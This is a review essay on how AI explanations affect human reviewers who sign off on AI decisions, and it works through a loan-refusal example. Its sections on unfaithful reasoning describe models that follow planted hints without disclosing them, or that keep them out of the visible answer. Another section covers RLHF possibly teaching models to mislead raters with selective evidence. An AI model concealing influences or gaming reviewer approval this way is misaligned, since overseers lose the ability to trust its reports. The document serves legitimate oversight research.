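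The overrides in the biographies experiment are harder to defend this way, because De-Arteaga says the explanations did not lead to fairer decisions either. The lenders' objections depended on their incentives. When their bonuses were tied to repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, which Chan regards as consistent with wilful ignorance. They avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial or left out the borrower's demographics.

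Reviewers may therefore miss a bad method that matters, as the clinicians did, or penalize a system for one that has little bearing on the case. In both experiments, the explanation gave people true information about how the system worked, but they also needed a way to tell from it whether the particular output was wrong.

### Written reasons for right and wrong advice

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any verdict, so more persuasive reasons might do more damage. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, while the rest also saw an explanation in a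 neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = .03). The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. The increase tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because people recognised that it was pushing them too hard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Marusich and colleagues also analysed right and wrong predictions separately, and found that reliance on the wrong ones had risen at least as much as reliance on the right ones.

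This result is more worrying than most because the participants learned the correct answer after every case, so they had 26 chances, counting the practice round, to find out that a good explanation could accompany a bad prediction. However, the breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, and the differences between styles of explanation were small. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, but Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts through newer models and, based on the accuracy and text of the outputs, don't expect very different results.

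A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found a clearer version of the same pattern, though only among lay people. Participants diagnosed skin conditions from photographs using an AI's answer, which came alone, with a language model's explanation, or with pictures of similar cases. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right, improving their accuracy by 13.4%. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6%, and its answer with an explanation lowered it by 21.1%. The explanations often pointed to features that are hard to see in a photograph, and lay people could not tell whether those features were there.

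The primary care physicians in the study resisted much better. AI improved their accuracy by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their performance, so they had a better idea of which diagnoses to doubt. That could be very useful in a sign-off process, but mainly if reviewers can refer doubtful cases to someone else.

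The evidence is split on whether expertise protects people. It did not protect Jabbour's clinicians, and Lane and colleagues found the same effects in experts and students. Expertise may help more when the expert can check the reason. A doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border. But an expert cannot establish from an application whether it deserves a judge's time, and a doctor shown a coloured patch on a rib has no specific claim to check.

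### An experiment in which explanations helped

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people more accurate. The researchers showed 240 people used-car advertisements with photographs and technical details and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave a recommendation, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that the model was right on 75% of them.

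Participants accepted 69.9% of the right recommendations without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong ones without explanations and 37.7% with them. Acceptance was therefore higher with explanations, by 4.7 points for right advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice. The accuracy formula from the start gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, which is the gain Mishra and colleagues found.

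People may have become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. Sensitivity (*d*′) rose from 0.27 to 0.35, but leniency rose as well, and the effect of explanations on approval did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The result for wrong advice is imprecise because each person saw only about four wrong recommendations. If approval of wrong advice starts at 40%, the confidence interval for approval with explanations runs from about 31% to about 44%. The best single description is that approval of wrong advice stayed about the same, but the data don't rule out a drop that a bank would care about.

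Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to participants following the more reliable source, the AI, more often. Every group was less accurate than the AI. The best group scored 67%, and would have scored higher by approving every recommendation without reading it. Overall, participants overrode more than twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

In another arm of the experiment, some participants saw the recommendation broken down into a verdict from the photographs and a verdict from the technical details. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the recommendation more likely to be right, as it normally would with separate assessments. It still influenced participants. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and lowered overrides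 of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Showing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing.

That last result goes against the idea that doubtful cases are always the easiest to sway. An advertisement is presumably harder to judge when its photographs and details conflict, yet the extra information swayed people only when they agreed. The comparison isn't clean, because the information itself differed (a conflict in one case and a consensus in the other), and the participants didn't know what a conflict implied about the AI's reliability. But it shows that an explanation can have its largest effect where the AI appears most confident.

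Mishra and colleagues also mention a similar result from an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. Explanations that listed the most important factors led people to adopt correct advice more often without making them worse at overriding bad advice. Marusich and colleagues cite Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), who asked visitors to an art festival to pick mushrooms in a simulated forest and found that explanations improved their decisions. This may be because people could compare the features in an explanation with the mushroom in front of them, but one study isn't enough to establish that.

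### Reasons that change where people look

Sometimes reasons don't change what people accept. *Tell me a story!*, by Martens and colleagues (2025), turned technical explanations into short narratives. Marusich and colleagues report that people found the narratives more convincing in at least 90% of cases and usually understood the model better, but did not agree with it more often.

Explanations can still have an effect that the acceptance rate doesn't show. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who draw up rosters, considered two sets of six suggested changes to a shift plan, one with brief reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing" and one without. On average, they accepted 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, but a sample this small can rule out only a large effect on acceptance.

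The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. Without reasons, the typical participant spent 71% of their viewing time on the shift plan, where a bad suggestion would show up. With reasons, the share was 64%, and most of the difference went to the panel with the suggestions. The researchers think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye.

The smaller share of time spent on the plan could be good or bad. A reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" may have told ward managers which shift to look at, so that they could check the suggestion with fewer glances, or it may have merely sounded right, so that they checked less. The results don't show which happened, because the study included no suggestions that were known to be wrong. Reading the reason would also account for some of the change, since more text on one panel leaves a smaller share of the time for everything else.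 The average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the times varied so much from person to person that the fall might not be real.

The eye movements suggest that people may review decisions differently at sign-off even when the acceptance rate doesn't change. For example, two ward managers could each accept four suggestions out of six, one after reading the roster and the other after reading the reasons.

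### What the average effect hides

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find little benefit from explanations. One by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) looks at explanations directly. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations brought no further improvement over predictions alone. The newest meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covers 106 experiments on human–AI teams in general. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

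An explanation can change how often reviewers approve a system's outputs without changing the accuracy of their decisions. If a system is right 75% of the time, and an explanation raises approval of its right outputs by three percentage points and of its wrong outputs by nine, the gain on the right outputs (0.75 × 3) cancels the loss on the wrong ones (0.25 × 9). Accuracy stays the same, but reviewers approve nine more of every 100 wrong outputs. Mishra and colleagues illustrate what a pooled accuracy figure can conceal with a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice.

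The average also combines people and tasks that explanations affect differently. In the skin study, the same kind of explanation hurt lay people's performance when the AI was wrong but had little effect on doctors'. In the screening experiment, explanations had no clear effect on factual rejections but a large effect on matters of opinion. A pooled estimate near zero could therefore mean that explanations did nothing, or that they helped people judge mushrooms and hurt their judgment of grant proposals. Chan found something similar within a single study, where participants undervalued explanations that complemented what they already knew about a borrower, even though those explanations made their decisions more accurate.

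The high error rates that researchers build into their experiments also affect the average. Suppose an explanation raises approval of the AI's decisions by five percentage points, whether the AI is right or wrong. In an experiment where the AI is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and the result goes into a meta-analysis as evidence that explanations neither help nor harm. At a bank whose model is right 95% of the time, the same explanation raises accuracy by 4.5 points. The bank might well credit the explanation with better oversight, even though its officers would confirm five more of every 100 wrongful refusals.

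## AI systems that describe their own reasoning

A language model can write both a recommendation and the reasons for it, as GPT-4 did in the MIT Solve experiment and the fact-checking model did in the study by Warren and colleagues. Readers can easily take these reasons for an account of how the model decided, but the reasons may leave out what actually determined the decision. They may also lead people to approve a wrong answer. Researchers have mostly studied the omissions by testing models and the mistaken approvals by testing people, so few experiments cover both.

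### Traces, summaries and justifications

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan, and the officer opens a panel headed "Reasoning". The panel could contain three quite different kinds of text.

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before it gives its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to work this way because it improves their answers. The model generates each new word based on what it has already written, so the trace can affect the recommendation. But much of the model's computation never appears as text. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect of these changes on the answer varied substantially from task to task. If a model gives the same answer however its trace is changed, the answer didn't depend on the trace.

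The panel might instead show a summary of the trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the raw trace and show users what seems to be a summary. Most people who review these models' output therefore never see the raw trace.

The officer might instead see a justification that a model wrote after being given the answer and asked why it was right. A model can justify a wrong answer this way too, and it doesn't have to be the model that produced the answer.

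The trace might discuss the applicant's postcode at length before the debts. The summary might omit the postcode to save space. The justification, which starts from the word "refuse", might cite only the debts. If the debts are real, the officer could check either text against the file and find no errors.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model's answer changes from B to C, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's text mentions the professor.

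In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and information that looked leaked or stolen. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the share was 53.9% for an expert's opinion, the hint most like something in a real loan file, which could contain a colleague's note recommending refusal.

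These figures concern everything the model wrote. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined the trace and the user-visible answer separately. Words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of the 10,506 cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A reader who saw only the answer would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in the first paper, was one of the worst here, as the hint appeared only in the trace in 92.5% of its cases. So a model can disclose an influence almost every time without a reviewer learning of it, if the reviewer sees only the answer.

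The exact percentages are uncertain. Young searched for keywords that include ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern". These are more likely to appear in a trace of several thousand words than in a short answer, so the gap between the two texts may partly reflect their length. The second paper also counted every answer that matched the hinted wrong option, including any the model would have given without the hint. In the first paper, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates for current systems could be quite different.

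The kind of hint can matter even more. Young cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a single faithfulness score for a model isn't very informative.

Failing this test is also more informative than passing it. If a model switches to the professor's answer and writes only about chemistry, its account is incomplete. If it mentions the professor, we know only that it disclosed one influence, which the researchers had made easy to spot. We don't know whether it left out others. A faithful account also doesn't make the answer right, since a model could accurately report that it relied on a misread payslip.

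### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues tested all three kinds of text on people. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates online, who were supposed to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose the problems so that half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each judgement they got right.

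The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full trace, and the third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, which a different DeepSeek model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

The first two columns below come from the paper. The last two give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the first two with the formulas given earlier. A lower criterion means a more lenient reader.

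| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

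A second table in the paper allows a check. Because half the answers were wrong,

false acceptance = 1 + share of right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy.

For the answer alone, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. It gives 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for arguments on both sides. The paper's two tables differ slightly, and this version reverses the order of the answer alone and the trace, but *d*′ changes by less than 0.1 in every group.

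Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative" because, they say, people accepted more answers whether or not they were correct. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones, as we would expect if the trace were informative. The phrase fits the one-sided argument slightly better, since that argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

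The paper also claims that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only the answer. It was 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided argument.

The significance tests don't support the claim, because they compare every group with the group that saw both sides. None of them tests whether a trace or a one-sided argument raised acceptance above the level for the answer alone. Two comparisons were significant. People who saw both sides judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (*p* = .032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided argument (*p* = .017). Both results come from a model that allows for differences between people and problems. In the paper's simpler comparisons, the intervals for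 both include zero and are wider than the model's. That is surprising, because allowing for repeated judgements by the same people usually widens intervals.

With so few people, even the gains in sensitivity are uncertain. Showing the trace raised *d*′ by 0.42 compared with showing the answer alone, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9 if we treat every judgement as independent. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but the paper reports only the pooled results.

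If the estimates are roughly right, the trace and the two-sided arguments improved sensitivity about equally, and the trace also made people more lenient. Which is better then depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, both led to the same accuracy, about 60%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same changes in approval would raise accuracy by about 13 percentage points with the trace and 7 with the two-sided arguments. A bank that cared mostly about wrongful refusals might still prefer the two-sided arguments, because they led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

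Before they saw each answer, participants reported whether they could solve the problem. On problems they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 51.2% with the one-sided argument and between 56% and 59% with the other three texts. On problems they knew at once, people who saw only the answer judged 80% correctly, compared with 64% for those who also saw the trace. These percentages come from small samples, and the paper doesn't test the differences. Still, the results don't fit the idea that explanations mainly mislead people who are unsure.

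Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 56.5% of the traces. The traces should have rated higher, because they came from the model that gave the answer, while another model wrote the arguments afterwards with instructions to defend that answer.

The ratings of the traces reveal how people used them. Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they found helpful, and 36% of the others. The published percentages imply that R1 was right in about 55% of the first group and 44% of the second. So an unhelpful trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer, and people treated it as a strong one. (They gave the rating after they had judged the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided against it.)

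### Missing steps and confident wording

Many borderline decisions, unlike exam problems, have no correct answer. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues chose moral judgements because people can dispute them. They showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation and a short description, along with an AI system's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Half the verdicts matched the label in an existing set of moral scenarios, and half contradicted it.

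The researchers started with sound reasoning from a version of GPT-4. They left some of it unchanged and edited the rest to remove a necessary step, introduce a contradiction or add a detail that was not in the picture. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
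|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught missing steps much less often than contradictions or invented details. Even the 39.4% detection rate for missing steps overstates how well people did, since 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none. Missing steps are harder to spot because the reader has no two sentences to compare, as they would with a contradiction. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also have found some of the missing steps too obvious to state, in which case ignoring the gap was reasonable.

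Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning of the six AI models the researchers examined. When the same models checked reasoning for errors, they had trouble finding omissions. Prompting a model to look for missing premises raised its detection rate to 90%, but the model then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

Reviewers may fail to notice an unfaithful explanation. A model that follows a professor's hint without mentioning the professor may still give an account with no gap in its logic. If the visible reasons are enough to justify the answer, even a very careful reader has no cause to suspect another influence.

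People also reported fewer errors when they were likely to accept the verdict. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the label, and 27% if it didn't. When the reasoning was contradictory, 55% and 82% did. People who saw a verdict they were likely to accept therefore missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. They were, if anything, slightly better at telling contradictory reasoning from sound reasoning (*d*′ of 1.9 against 1.5), but they seem to have wanted stronger evidence before reporting an error. A reviewer who already leans towards refusal may likewise be slow to object to bad reasons for refusing.

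Confident wording had a smaller effect. The researchers changed the tone with words such as "might" or "definitely", and the share of people who reported an error fell from 50.4% for hedged reasoning to 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident reasoning. These rates seem to include responses to sound reasoning, because they average close to the 48% for all four kinds of reasoning in the table. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, including errors that weren't there. Average agreement hardly changed (3.70 for hedged, 3.85 for neutral and 3.78 for confident reasoning), so the experiment doesn't show that a confident tone would get more decisions approved.

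People who missed an error agreed with the verdict more than people who noticed one (4.08 versus 3.30). Missing the error may have led them to agree more, or people who agreed with the verdict may have looked less hard for errors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish which caused which.

Many of these cases may also not have seemed borderline to the people who judged them. When the reasoning was sound, average agreement was 5.86 for verdicts that matched the label and 2.54 for those that didn't. Most participants evidently had their own view, which usually matched the label.

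### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. This training rewards outputs that raters approve of, and their approval depends on what they can detect.

Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers with a plain argument and 65% of wrong answers with a polished one. A model can earn more approval by getting more answers right, but when a question is too hard for it, polishing its argument can still raise its chance of approval by 25 percentage points. Danry and colleagues prompted a model to write deceptive explanations, but the same kind of text could emerge here without such a prompt or any intent to deceive, by people or the model.

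In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches language models to mislead people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers using models that had learned to predict human judgements, and rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because that resembled how people checked the code. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

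Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, and of the programs by 14.3 points. It barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. Participants' comments suggested that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or made-up evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests people wrote to check them.

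The results for wrong answers come close to isolating the effect of the explanation. Wen and colleagues compared false acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had only two possible answers, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, with a different argument. False acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. These changes are much larger than those in most of the experiments on explanations.

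These findings are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and made it very easy for the model to earn reward in unintended ways. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the original paper doesn't show that ordinary training leads models to do so.

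The human judgements may still be informative, since people did read those arguments and accept the wrong answers. They suggest how badly a convincing argument can mislead people under time pressure. But the paper is no longer good evidence that standard training makes models write such arguments, or of how often they would write them.

Models might also become more convincing simply because they become more capable. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which language models argued for an answer that was right only half the time. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models, and the judges' accuracy fell as a result. Khan and colleagues assigned each model its side, so the experiment doesn't show how often a strong model would choose to defend a wrong answer.

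A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't encourage a model to describe its reasoning accurately. Chen and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young suggests that models may learn to leave a hint out of the visible answer, where it might look suspicious, while still using it in the reasoning trace. That would fit the results on the 12 models, but Young didn't test it by varying how the models were trained. If approval does reward selective accounts, an AI agent that writes its own requests for permission could have the same incentive.

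### Checking an answer after reading it

Careful reviewers can look for evidence beyond a model's own account. But they usually do this after reading the model's answer, and confirmation bias may then lead them to give too much weight to whatever supports it.

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated the probability that each option was right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasons and revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was in fact correct 75% of the time. Finally, they researched each question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate.

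The research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This happened in both waves of the experiment, although people in the second wave earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research still had some use, because people moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. They think people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. In their example, GPT-4 correctly translated most of a Lojban sentence before choosing between two verbs. Someone could look up several of the easy words and feel reassured, although only the choice of verb mattered.

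This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the easiest evidence to find may also have been misleading, so people who had never seen the model's answer might have made the same mistakes. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by showing different people opposite answers to the same question before they begin their research.

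In a small comparison group, ten people did the research without any help from AI and got 73% of the questions right. The two groups that read GPT-4's answers first got 73% and 74%, so there is no sign that reading the answers made people more or less accurate overall. Accepting every GPT-4 answer unread would have given 75%.

One of the two main groups also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

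An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether showing people both sides would counter the bias. The 192 participants each answered four questions with help from the older model GPT-3.5, which had got three of the four right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They moved less towards its original answer than the others, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the two arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

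The benefit on wrong answers was found in an exploratory analysis and was partly due to the model correcting itself. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant could be right by agreeing with it. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking the question in different ways. That method relies on the model being inconsistent, so it would work less well if the model consistently defended a wrong answer.

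Reading both sides also made people's final probabilities less accurate on average, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for people who hadn't seen the two arguments (lower is better). The model was right on three out of four questions, so people who became more doubtful of all its answers lost some of the benefit of following it.

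## What a human sign-off shows when an explanation can sway it

A bank whose officers sign off every refusal can tell an applicant, an auditor or a court that a competent person reviewed the case and agreed. The value of that assurance depends on how the officers respond when the AI system is wrong, and an explanation on their screens can change that response.

### A sign-off as evidence

The worry about explanations rests on three premises:

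1. People treat a sign-off as evidence that the decision is sound.
2. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often reviewers approve sound decisions than unsound ones.
3. An explanation can lead reviewers to approve more of both, and bring the two approval rates closer together in proportion.

If all three are true, a sign-off from someone who has read an explanation can be weaker evidence than one from someone who hasn't, even though the explanation produces more sign-offs.

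The second premise is Bayes' rule:

odds that an approved decision is sound = odds before review × P(approve | sound) / P(approve | unsound)

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. If it is 1, reviewers approve sound and unsound decisions equally often, so a sign-off is no evidence that a decision is sound. For example, if half of a system's recommendations are sound, then about half of the approved ones are sound too.

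| | Sound, approved | Unsound, approved | Likelihood ratio | Approved decisions that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 1.40 | 58% |
| Explanation | 80% | 65% | 1.23 | 55% |

The ratio falls because approvals of unsound decisions grew by 30% and approvals of sound ones by only 14%. An equal rise in percentage points would also have lowered it, because the unsound rate starts from a smaller base. The reviewers needn't have become any worse at telling the two apart. If their sensitivity stays the same and their cut-off drops by 0.3, the rates become 79.5% and 61.8%, and the ratio is 1.29. (Overrides become slightly better evidence of a fault. In the table's example, the share of overridden decisions that are unsound rises from 62.5% to 63.6%.)

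An explanation can improve final decisions while making each sign-off weaker evidence that the approved decision is sound. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and approval rates match those in the table. The explanation then raises the share of correct final decisions from 68% to 75.5%, but lowers the share of approved decisions that are sound from 92.6% to 91.7%. The bank might reasonably keep the explanation, but it should give each sign-off less weight.

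The third premise is only that an explanation *can* lower the ratio, and there is little evidence that explanations usually do. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the ratio fell from 2.05 with a bare restatement of the verdict to 1.93 with an explanation. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, it rose from 1.17 to 1.20. In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, it rose from 1.11 with the answer alone to 1.28 with a one-sided argument. None of these experiments was large enough to establish that the ratio had changed.

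A sign-off can be strong evidence even from a reviewer who is less accurate than the system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the psychology and law of oversight, describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who get 80% right. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the doctor decides before seeing the tool's answer, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the tool is right 69% of the time, so a doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would reduce overall accuracy to 80%. Agreement is strong evidence here because the doctor judged independently. If the doctor reads the tool's reasons first and adopts them, agreement becomes more common but is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

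### Which cases reach the reviewer

Many organisations automate the clear cases and send people only the doubtful ones. This saves time, but reviewers then mostly see cases where a small influence can change the decision.

Suppose a bank sends its officers 1,000 doubtful recommendations, and they would approve 500 of them without an explanation. A shift of 12 percentage points, about what the cut-off model gave for cases on the line, adds 120 approvals. In the earlier batch of 1,000, where only a tenth of the cases were on the line, the same explanation added about 23. If half of the doubtful recommendations are unsound and officers can't tell which, 60 of the 120 extra approvals are false acceptances. The likelihood ratio is then 1 with or without the explanation, so a sign-off in this batch is no evidence that a recommendation is sound in either case.

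A bank could easily miss this problem. If it tested the explanation on a random sample of all its cases, it would find that approvals rose by about two points and might conclude the text was harmless. Its officers' record on ordinary cases would also make their approvals of borderline cases look more reliable than they are. In the cut-off model, a reviewer who approves 84% of clearly sound outputs and 16% of clearly unsound ones is 5.3 times as likely to approve a sound output as an unsound one. When the outputs lie only a quarter as far from the line, the same reviewer approves 60% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

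The rule that selects cases for human review also matters. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions. A hypothetical rule would have sent an output to a human reviewer if the model's score for a topic was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version of the instructions, although all eight versions were about equally accurate.

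With the standard instructions, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. The model agreed with human coders on 69.6% of all questions and on 83.6% of the unflagged ones, which implies about 45% agreement on the flagged ones, so the rule was good at finding errors. When the model was instructed to reason step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs and missed almost all the errors. In that version, the score may come from a point in the text before the final answer, so it may not measure confidence in the answer. An organisation could truthfully say in both cases that people review the uncertain outputs.

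Yorke did not test any reviewers. People may find it easy to judge outputs that a model is unsure about, and explanations would then sway them less than the calculation above suggests. But people would probably also disagree about a question on a women's refuge in financial trouble, which some versions of the model classed as crime and others as social welfare.

### Responsibility, learning and grounds to object

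A sign-off also has purposes other than providing evidence. It identifies someone who can answer for the decision and gives the applicant a person to complain to, and it could do both even if it were worthless as evidence. But the public may not separate these purposes from its value as evidence. The In-Mind review cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved, and warns that a human's presence can raise trust without improving anything.

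Holding a reviewer responsible also seems fair only if the reviewer had a real chance to catch the error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe users of AI agents as potential "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. Suppose the bank's explanation raises approval of unsound refusals from 50% to 65%. Officers then approve 15 more of every 100 unsound refusals because of text that the bank chose to display. The officers should still have read the files, but the bank shares the blame.

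Reviewers might learn from experience which explanations to distrust, but only if they get feedback, which loan officers don't get on refusals. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions even when participants got immediate feedback. Passi and Singh add that highly reliable systems can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. A reviewer who has seen 200 good explanations in a row has correctly learned that the system is usually reliable, but is poorly prepared to scrutinize the next explanation.

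The most serious objection is that without explanations, people have no grounds to challenge a decision. An applicant who hears only "refused" can't point out that the bank misread a payslip, and an officer who sees only "refuse" can't notice that the model relied on the applicant's sex. This is a strong argument against hiding reasons, but the three premises don't require that. They imply that the bank should measure approval rates with the explanation on the screen, because its officers see it when they sign. The applicant and the officer also need reasons at different times, so the bank could give the officer the file first and the system's reasons later, and still send the applicant a full explanation.

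### How hidden reasons can persuade more

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model in which hiding an AI's reasons makes an expert more likely to follow the AI.

In the model, an expert and an AI can disagree for two reasons. The AI may have taken into account something the expert overlooked, which Li and colleagues call an attention difference. Or both may have used the same facts but weighed them differently, which is a comprehension difference. The experts update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They always change their minds when the AI points out something they missed, but if it weighed the same facts differently, they give way only if their own judgement is sufficiently worse than the AI's.

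Suppose a loan officer leans towards granting 100 loans that the AI recommends refusing. In 40 of these cases, the AI has found a debt that the officer missed, and refusal is right. In the other 60, both have seen the same gap in employment, and refusal is right in 27. If the officer can see the AI's reasons, they approve the 40 refusals that rest on a debt and override the other 60. They are then right in 73 cases, made up of all 40 approvals and 33 of the overrides.

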